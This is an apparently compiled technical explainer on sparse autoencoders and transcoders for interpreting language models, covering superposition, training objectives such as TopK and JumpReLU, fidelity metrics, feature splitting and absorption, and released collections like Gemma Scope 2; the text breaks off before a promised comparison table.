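# Sparse replacement models of neural networks: how they are trained, what their errors mean, and how their features compare across models

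## What a sparse replacement model is

A sparse replacement model is a model trained to imitate one part of a neural network. It represents whatever passes through that part using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers build these models because the original network is hard to read. At any single point, a language model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them nonzero, and no one number means much alone. Sixty active features with labels like "Arabic script" or "DNA sequence" are much easier to work with. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. By the end of 2025, sparse replacement models were common enough to be released in large sets. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer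 of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A sparse replacement model never imitates the original network exactly, so anyone who uses it to explain the network has to know what the replacement leaves out and whether it gets its results the same way the network does.

### The network underneath

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. For each position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

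h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far and uses them to mix information from the stream at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP then adds a weighted combination of the neurons' outputs back to the stream.

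Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore replace one component's output with an imitation and run the rest of the network unchanged.

The vector that a network holds at one layer for one token is an activation. (Confusingly, the same word also means the strength with which a single neuron or feature fires.)

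### Neurons and superposition

Individual neurons are poor units for interpreting a language model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it fired tells you very little about the text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

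The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes in detail. Suppose that each property a network represents has its own direction in activation space, and that the distance along that direction gives the property's strength. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 perpendicular directions but for very many more that are almost perpendicular, so a network could store more properties than it has dimensions. These properties would interfere with each other, because when one is present, the readouts for others whose directions aren't quite perpendicular to it pick up a little of it too. If every property is rare, properties that interfere seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can remove the small false readings.

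*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two properties are stored in a single number, which is 1 when only the first is present, -1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are. One ReLU detects positive values and another detects negative values, so the pair reads both properties correctly except when both are present. If each property occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each. A linear readout can account for at most half, however rare the properties are.

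Trained networks, at least small ones, do find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress 20 synthetic properties into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important properties and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU on the output did the same when the properties were usually present, but as they became rarer it stored more than five, at first in opposed pairs like the one above. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

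Polysemantic neurons do not show that a network uses superposition. If two properties lie on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both properties even though the directions don't overlap. Training can also produce mixed neurons because they lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that the methods described next can find readable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features is weak evidence for it.

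### Dictionaries

If a network represents properties as directions that do not line up with its neurons, one can try to learn those directions from data. The literature uses "feature" for both the property in the network and the learned unit meant to capture it. The two can differ, so from here on "feature" means only the learned unit, and whether the network itself uses anything like it has to be tested. The full set of learned features is called a dictionary.

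A dictionary has two halves. The encoder decides how strongly each feature fires on an activation x, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here W, b and c are learned parameters, dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature fires, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

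In a three-dimensional example, two features have the directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is x = (4.2, 1.6, 0.5), which is 3d₁ + 2d₂ plus an error of (0, 0, 0.5). Two features in three dimensions are too few for superposition proper, but their directions overlap. Projecting x onto each direction therefore gives 4.2 and 3.8 instead of 3 and 2, because each projection includes a share of the other feature. An encoder that weights the coordinates by (1, −0.75, 0) for the first feature and (0, 1.25, 0) for the second gets exactly 3 and 2. This is why the encoder has its own weights instead of reusing the decoder's directions.

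When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions give the same activation. Sparsity, the requirement that few features be active at once, narrows the choice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Position* on the grounds that a whole corpus involves a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few. Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms that are much stronger than a one-layer encoder at finding sparse combinations. They chose the one-layer encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the network itself cannot access, whereas an encoder built much like an MLP layer should have roughly the same abilities as an MLP layer.

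Bricken and colleagues studied a network with 512 neurons in its MLP, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature from a dictionary of 4,096 fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature makes the network worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron most similar to it in activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining individual neurons would not have revealed the feature. They chose this feature because it was easy to test, and the typical feature is less clear-cut.

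### Rebuilding an activation, imitating a layer

The model described so far, which reconstructs its own input, is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It describes what is represented at one point in the network. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes a layer's input and predicts that layer's output, so it approximates the layer's computation.

The difference matters as soon as one asks how anything came about. Imagine an MLP that detects questions in French by combining "this is French" with "this is a question". An SAE on the MLP's output may well have a feature for French questions, but its weights hold no information about how the MLP gets there from its input. A transcoder's feature has to pick out French questions from the input, and its encoder weights therefore show which directions in that input set it off. (They show what sets off the transcoder's feature. Whether the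 MLP responds to the same things is a separate matter.)

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained jointly on several layers or several models. When researchers replace a network's MLPs with transcoders and run the resulting hybrid, they call it a replacement model.

### Measuring the fit

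Four quantities recur throughout the literature, and each can look good while another looks bad.

**L0** is the average number of features active per token. A model with a lower L0 is easier to read but, all else equal, harder to fit. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper on the model Qwen3-1.7B, uses dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features with an L0 of 80 or 160. With the larger dictionary and an L0 of 80, about one feature in 800 is active on a given token.

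*Jumping Ahead* (2024) defines the **fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** as the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than guessing the mean. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 − FVU.

**The rise in next-token loss** comes from splicing: run the network, replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers continue from there, and see how much worse the predictions get. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next. Many papers convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovered, for which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula

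1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "with zeros" means wiping the activation out altogether. The percentage can flatter. Say the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction 2.5, and the loss with zeros 12. Loss recovered is then 95%, which sounds excellent, yet a rise of 0.5 means that the probability on the right token has fallen, in the geometric mean, to about 61% of what it was. Wiping out a whole activation is so destructive that almost anything compares well with it. The plain rise is the more honest figure, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses it as the main measure of fidelity.

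**Output agreement** compares the two networks' predictions directly. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss changes in the other probabilities. Suppose the original network gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the spliced network gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first token is correct. The loss is the same for both networks, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is 0.22. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports a score based on KL divergence for this reason. A cruder measure counts how often the two networks give the highest probability to the same token.

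*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the cruder count to a full replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaced every MLP of an 18-layer language model. The largest replacement model had the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. But 50% is still far too low to rely on the replacement without checking it against the original. Replacing every MLP is also a much harsher test than replacing one, because errors in earlier layers shift the inputs to later layers, and these shifted inputs are unlike anything in the transcoder's training data.

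### A small error that decides the output

In the three-coordinate example, the activation (4.2, 1.6, 0.5) has a squared length of 20.45, and the error (0, 0, 0.5) has a squared length of 0.25, about 1.2% of the total. If that percentage were typical of the data and the mean activation were zero, the dictionary would have an FVU of about 0.012, which most people would consider very good.

Suppose that a later layer uses only the third coordinate, and that the network outputs "yes" when it is above 0.25 and "no" otherwise. The original network outputs "yes", but the spliced network outputs "no" because its third coordinate is zero. The output depends entirely on the 1.2% that the two features don't account for. A large error can just as easily have no effect on the output, if it lies in a direction that no later layer uses. FVU measures the size of the error, not how much it changes the output.

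On average, real errors seem to raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the errors of SAEs on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B model into two components and found that this held for both. But explanations of a model's behaviour are usually about single prompts, and a small part of the error can determine the answer on many of these without much effect on the average over ordinary text. The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. *Gemma Scope* found a consistently larger rise in loss for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on the output of one MLP or attention block. It conjectures that small errors in the stream can do substantial damage, while the network tolerates fairly large errors in a single block's output.

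### Fit, mechanism and ownership

These measures all test how well a replacement imitates the original, but a replacement could pass every one and still reach its answers by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in on a single prompt so that the outputs match exactly, and they warn that even this does not guarantee the same mechanism. Two functions can agree on one input and differ when that input changes slightly. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) proposes a partial check, which is to compare the original and the spliced network at every later layer as well as at the output. If the activations stay close throughout, the spliced network is less likely to be computing its output differently. Shi and colleagues use "functional substitution" for a replacement that need only preserve behaviour, and "mechanistic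 faithfulness" for an account that must correctly predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

A good fit doesn't show whether the features belong to the network or to the training run that produced them. In the example, a dictionary with one feature along (0.93, 0.36, 0), firing at a strength of 4.49, rebuilds the same activation with the same error as the first dictionary, but with one active feature instead of two. If the two original properties nearly always occur together in those proportions, training that rewards sparsity will favor the merged feature, even if the network uses them separately.

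Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They found similar Arabic-script features in two transformers trained from different random starting points, with a correlation of 0.91 between the features' activity, so this feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, both transformers learned from the same dataset, and a distinctive script is one of the easiest patterns to find in it.

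## Training a sparse autoencoder to reproduce activations

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a network on ordinary text and store the activation at a chosen layer for every token. They shuffle this large sample of activations so that each batch mixes tokens from many documents. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Raw activations need some preparation before training. Their typical size can vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so McDougall and colleagues divide them by a constant that brings the average squared length to 1, which makes it easier to reuse the same settings across layers. A few activations, most often at the first token of a text, are so long that they would dominate the squared error. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen language models, leaves these out of training.

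Training then repeats these steps. For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, called the pre-activation zᵢ. An activation function sets most of these sums to zero, and the remaining values are the feature strengths fᵢ. The decoder turns these strengths into the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², often with a penalty for using many features. An optimiser calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. McDougall and colleagues use 4,096 activations per step.

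In the earlier three-coordinate example, training can lead to the merged feature because it gives a lower loss. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the strengths, the two separate features, with strengths 3 and 2, give a loss of 0.75, made up of 0.25 for reconstruction error and 0.5 for the penalty. The merged feature, with strength 4.49, gives a loss of about 0.70.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

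The obvious penalty is the number of active features. But that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser nothing to follow. Early SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty instead, which is the sum of the strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. But training can also reduce the penalty without making fewer features active. For example, dividing every strength by ten and making every direction ten times longer leaves x̂ unchanged and cuts the penalty to a tenth. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

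The L1 penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, an effect called shrinkage. Take an activation that consists of a single feature's direction at a true strength of a. If the SAE reports a strength of f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.5. The loss is then 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, compared with 3 for reporting the strength correctly. Any true strength below λ/2 comes out as zero. Removing weak features is what the penalty is for, but it can't do that without also understating the strong ones. (Crosscoders trained with L1 have the same problem, and it complicates comparisons between models.)

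Gated SAEs, an early remedy, compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, and they apply the sparsity penalty only to the first computation. Most recent SAEs drop the L1 penalty altogether.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest pre-activations, otherwise 0

No sparsity penalty pushes the feature strengths down, so a true strength of 3 stays at 3 as long as the feature is among the top k. L0 equals k by construction, so the researcher also doesn't have to search for a good λ. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a dense technical phrase.

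BatchTopK relaxes this by sharing the budget across a batch of B tokens:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the B × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch, otherwise 0

Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and the other with 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.3 for the second, so it discards a 3 and keeps a 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. But this makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch, which is unsuitable for analysing a single text. So after training, one fixed threshold for all features replaces the batch rule.

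JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ, which it learns during training:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

In the one-feature case, turning the feature on adds λ to the loss and removes an error of a², so the feature should be active when a is above √λ. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 stays at 3 and a strength of 0.9 becomes 0. This is much closer to what people wanted from L1, but the penalty again depends on the number of active features, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. JumpReLU training instead uses an approximate gradient estimated from pre-activations near the threshold, which adds a setting for how near they must be.

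Another nuisance is that λ doesn't tell you in advance what L0 you'll get. McDougall and colleagues replace the plain count with a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target L*:

λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)²

Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the closest reconstructions at equal sparsity but needs the most tuning, and that TopK is the practical choice when computing power is limited. They also warn that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. This isn't very surprising, since a smaller error can still do more damage to the output. For a few SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues add a short final stage of training in which the loss also includes the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the spliced network's.

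### Features that never fire, and features that fire too often

A feature that never fires on the training data is called dead. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction and usually gets no gradient, so training can't bring it back into use. Barez and colleagues say that dead features make up 10 to 50% of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE. A feature can die because it initially pointed in a direction where few activations lie, or because a strong penalty stopped it from firing before it became useful.

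One remedy for dead features is to raise the sparsity penalty gradually, as in Gemma Scope 2, where it climbs from zero over the first 50,000 steps. Another is resampling. Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead features new weights based on activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that dead features get a gradient again. The Qwen Team used this loss with a weight of 1/32 and had a negligible number of dead features in almost all its SAEs. Dead features therefore now look like a tuning problem rather than a basic limit of the method.

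Researchers found features in SAEs for Gemma 2 that fired on 10 to 50% of tokens and came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the optimal L1-trained SAE for a single quantity that varies along one direction. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half the inputs, one feature is enough. Otherwise, the best solution uses two features with opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below, because a feature's strength can't be negative. The pairs may therefore represent ordinary quantities that are nearly always present.

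McDougall and colleagues penalise such features directly and report that they can eliminate every feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens. The quantity those features represented is still in the activation, so it must end up in other features or in the error.

### Sparsity against fit

Whatever the activation function, allowing more active features gives a closer fit. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, as a baseline for a new method. Going from 40 active features per token to 320 reduced the FVU from about 0.18 to about 0.10. This left eight times as many features to interpret per token, and a little more than half the error remained. Comparing two SAEs by FVU is therefore close to meaningless unless their L0 is similar.

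There is only weak evidence that a higher L0 makes individual features harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues had a language model explain each feature from example texts, then use the explanation to guess which other texts would make the feature fire. SAEs with a higher L0 or more features fitted the activations better, with no significant change in these scores, although features that fired more often scored slightly lower. The scores only measure whether someone can describe when a feature fires, and an SAE can fit well and score well without recovering the properties that generated the data.

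### More features, and the error that remains

The other way to reduce the error is to make the dictionary wider. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes, including some on GPT-4, and looked at how the squared error fell as the number of features n grew. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the best fit was a power law plus a constant:

error(n) ≈ E + A/n^γ

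The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but E does not. If the fit holds beyond the sizes tested, widening the dictionary alone cannot reduce the error below E. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations contain some densely structured material, such as random noise, that a small number of features can't capture.

That was a fit to one set of SAEs in 2024, and a fitted constant can be an artefact of stopping too early, but later work makes this less likely. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examined SAEs of very different widths on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. As width grew, the total error fell, but the part that no linear function of the activation could predict stayed roughly constant. The curve fitted to the total error levelled off even higher than that part. The wide SAEs also reconstructed poorly on largely the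 same tokens as the narrow ones, which you wouldn't expect if each increase in width fixed the errors on a new portion of the text. The levelling-off is still an extrapolation, and the constant applies at a fixed L0, so allowing more active features can lower it.

### Splitting and absorption

Bussmann and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the extra features in a wider dictionary capture properties the smaller dictionary missed, while others are finer-grained versions of features it already had. The second outcome is called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE may instead have separate features for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text, with no general base64 feature.

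Absorption happens within a single dictionary. An SAE might have one feature that seems to fire on words starting with S and another that fires on the word "short". On "short", the general feature stays off because the specific feature's direction already includes part of the general one's. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss such words, with no warning and no obvious pattern. Researchers can find these misses by training a linear classifier for the same property and looking for tokens where the classifier responds strongly and the feature does not.

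A small calculation shows how both effects follow from the training objective. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0), "labrador" has the direction (0, 1), and the network represents a labrador as (1, 1), meaning that both properties are present at strength 1. A dictionary with those two directions reconstructs the labrador exactly with a total strength of 2. If the second feature instead points along (1, 1), scaled to length 1, it reconstructs the labrador alone with a strength of 1.41, and the dog feature is off for labradors. The reconstruction is equally exact, but the L1 penalty is lower. A penalty on the number of active features is also lower, because only one feature is active instead of two.

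Dorrell proves a more general result for L1 dictionaries. If one feature fires only when another does, the pair can't be part of an optimal solution unless both point in exactly the same direction. Otherwise, you could reduce the L1 penalty by tilting the specific feature slightly towards the general one and lowering the general one's strength to compensate. The general feature is always active when the specific one fires, so its strength never has to go below zero.

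He then checked an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text it was trained on, none of about 14 million feature pairs broke the condition. Some pairs did when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia, or on code. For example, a feature for French loan words fired throughout the French text, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" fired. The clean separation on the original text is therefore partly a result of fitting the SAE to that text, and it is not evidence that the network lacks general concepts with more specific ones under them.

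A single concept may be split across many features, which makes a network harder to study. In a test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku involving the word "during", no single feature fired on all twelve prompts. This could result from splitting or from the network handling the twelve cases differently, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues proposed a direct response in 2025, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its features in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first m features each time, for several values of m. Writing x̂ₘ for the reconstruction from the first m features, the error term becomes

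‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖²

The shortest list has to reproduce all the activations on its own, so training fills it with broad features. Later features can then add detail.

In the dog example, suppose the short list contains "dog" but not "labrador". If the dog feature stays off for labradors, the short list reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption now adds 1 to the reconstruction error and reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, or about 0.06 for λ = 0.1, so it increases the total loss.

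With Matryoshka training, two features that always appear in the same lists can still absorb one another, because every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other. The additional error terms also trade off against the final one, so the full dictionary can at best match the fit of an ordinary SAE of the same size and L0. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but still list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open problem.

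### When a property is a curve

Splitting can in principle continue indefinitely. Dorrell shows that, with enough features, an L1 dictionary can minimize its loss by giving every data point its own feature. Whether real SAEs approach this extreme depends on how the network represents things, and the concern is with curved representations.

A network might store the time of day as a point on a circle, a structure called a feature manifold. Four features can cover the circle roughly, and forty can cover it more precisely, each firing on a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of features covered it. A dictionary that uses this many features for one property has fewer left for rare properties.

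Their model treats training as dividing a limited number of features among properties. It assumes the i-th most common property appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). If every property is either on or off, each needs one feature, so a dictionary of N features captures the N most common properties and the remaining error falls as 1/N^α. This power law has no constant term, so the E in Gao and colleagues' fit would have to come from something else.

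Suppose the most common property is a curve whose error falls as 1/n^β when n features cover it. The n-th feature on the curve reduces the error by an amount proportional to 1/n^(1+β), while a feature for the i-th property reduces it by an amount proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The best allocation makes these two gains equal, so i, the number of properties found, grows in proportion to n^((1+β)/(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1 and the curve takes a growing share of the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the number of properties found grows only about sixfold when the number of features on the curve grows tenfold. In one simulation with α = 0.5 and β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million properties.

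So far this is only a possibility for real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know α or β for actual networks. They also found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss levelled off early and the SAE stopped adding features. If real curved representations look like that, the problem may never arise.

### Several layers at once, or a whole message

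The SAEs described so far treat each layer and each token separately. Two designs from 2026 change only what the SAE is trained to reconstruct.

The first deals with repetition between layers. Since the residual stream carries most of its contents forward, SAEs at layers 6 and 12 will spend many of their features on the same information. Poduval and colleagues fit a linear map (plus a constant) from one chosen layer to the next and train the later SAE only on what the map can't predict:

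r₁₂ = h₁₂ − (A·h₆ + c)

To reconstruct layer 12, they apply the map to the reconstruction of layer 6 and add the SAE's reconstruction of r₁₂. They call the result a residualized SAE.

On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86%, against 82 to 90%). But when SAEs replaced all four layers and each received the original network's activations, the residualized ones gave better predictions at every sparsity level. With 320 active features per dictionary, their loss was 2.398, against 2.260 for the original network. In a harder and more realistic test, where later SAEs received activations already altered by the earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs gave better predictions when few features were active, and residualized ones did at 160 and 320 active features.

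The comparison slightly favors the new method, because it reconstructs layer 18 using features from all four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE uses features from only one. Still, it is a clear example of a worse FVU accompanying better predictions.

The second design reduces the number of feature activations per message. An SAE with an L0 of 50 produces 50,000 feature activations on a message of 1,000 tokens, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the residual stream over all the tokens in a message and train the SAE on these averages, so the whole message has about 50 active features. They trained one SAE of each type on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

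In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest features of the ordinary SAE concern digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged one concerns wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging loses detail. A language model acting as judge picked the right message from ten 74% of the time using the turn-averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features. But it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time when asked which set described the message more completely. Der and colleagues published this in a collection of preliminary results, which readers are asked to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

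### Open collections

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use SAEs that others have released. Two of the largest recent collections are Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, and Qwen-Scope.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, pretrained and instruction-tuned | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from 1.7B to 35B, all pretrained versions except one |
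| Where the SAEs sit | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, at every layer | Residual stream, at every layer |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Features per SAE | About 16,000 or 256,000; up to a million at four selected layers | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| L0 | 10 or 100; 10, 50 or 150 at the selected layers | 50 or 100 |
| Other models | Transcoders at every layer, crosscoders over four layers, cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B models only | None |

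Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the description that accompanies one of the downloads, confirms that there are SAEs at three places per layer and transcoders at every layer, for all five model sizes and for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. To make the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs for the pretrained models and continued training them on conversations made up of real user prompts and the Gemma models' answers. This saves computing time and makes the two sets of SAEs easy to compare, but their features resemble each other partly because they share a starting point.

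The Qwen Team presents its SAEs mainly as tools for developing models. In one example, a model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from designing new SAEs. It says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical work such as debugging strange model behaviour.

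## Transcoders: imitating what a layer computes

Tracing causes through an MLP with SAEs is awkward because every neuron applies a nonlinear function. If you put one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, you have to follow the effects of the input features through those neurons.

The MLP in the earlier example could detect questions in French with a single neuron that computes ReLU(F + Q − 1.5), where F is 1 if the text is French and Q is 1 if it is a question. A common measure of F's influence is the gradient, meaning how much the output changes when F changes slightly. On a French question the gradient is 1, so F looks important. On a French statement it is 0, because the neuron is off and a slight change won't turn it on, so F looks irrelevant. Neither gradient shows that the neuron activates only when the text is both French and a question.

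A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and an SAE feature typically depends on many of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the practical difficulty. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames caused a later feature to fire, but not whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but no longer explains any particular prompt.

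### Moving the nonlinearity into the features

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP with sparse features, so there are no neurons left to trace through. In the form that Dunefsky and colleagues used, it has the same parts as an SAE:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

TC(x) = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

Here x is the MLP's input. The only change from an L1-trained SAE is that the target is the MLP's output. This task is harder than reconstructing the MLP's output with an SAE, because the SAE receives that output as its input.

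The nonlinearity hasn't gone away, but it now sits in each feature's own decision to fire. A feature computes one weighted sum of the residual stream and fires if the sum is high enough. Since every component adds its output to the stream, an earlier feature i contributes a simple product to the weighted sum of a later feature j at the same token (leaving normalisation aside):

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that the earlier feature writes and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder weights. If the earlier feature fires at 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. On another prompt it may fire at 1 and contribute 0.5. The dot product stays the same on every prompt, and you can compute it without running the network at all. Effects that travel from one token to another also depend on the attention weights, which do change with the prompt.

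The same calculation works for token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate one feature of a transcoder for the first MLP in GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature appears to fire on Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones. They inferred this from the weights, without looking at any text on which the feature fired.

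Fixed weights can also be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that fire on addition problems and examined their connections on about 150 million tokens. A significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that never fired on the same data, so those connections probably had no effect on those tokens. When millions of directions share a space of a few thousand dimensions, some will line up by accident. A large weight therefore shows only that one feature could activate another, and you still have to check whether it ever does.

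### Adding a linear path

A sparse transcoder has trouble imitating linear operations that change every dimension of the input, which an MLP does easily. Suppose an MLP, among other things, shrinks its whole input by 10%. In a stream of 768 dimensions, that affects all 768. A single matrix can do this exactly, but a transcoder with 32 active features can only output a combination of 32 directions, so it would need many more features to do the same.

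Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give the transcoder such a matrix. Their skip transcoder computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

where S is a learned matrix with no sparsity requirement. The features then only have to account for what a linear map can't do.

They compared SAEs on MLP outputs with both kinds of transcoder, all using TopK. They scored interpretability with a method similar to that of McDougall and colleagues, in which a language model reads an explanation of a feature and predicts which texts make it fire. The table gives the accuracy of those predictions (detection), where chance is 50%, and the percentage rise in next-token loss after each SAE or transcoder is spliced into the model.

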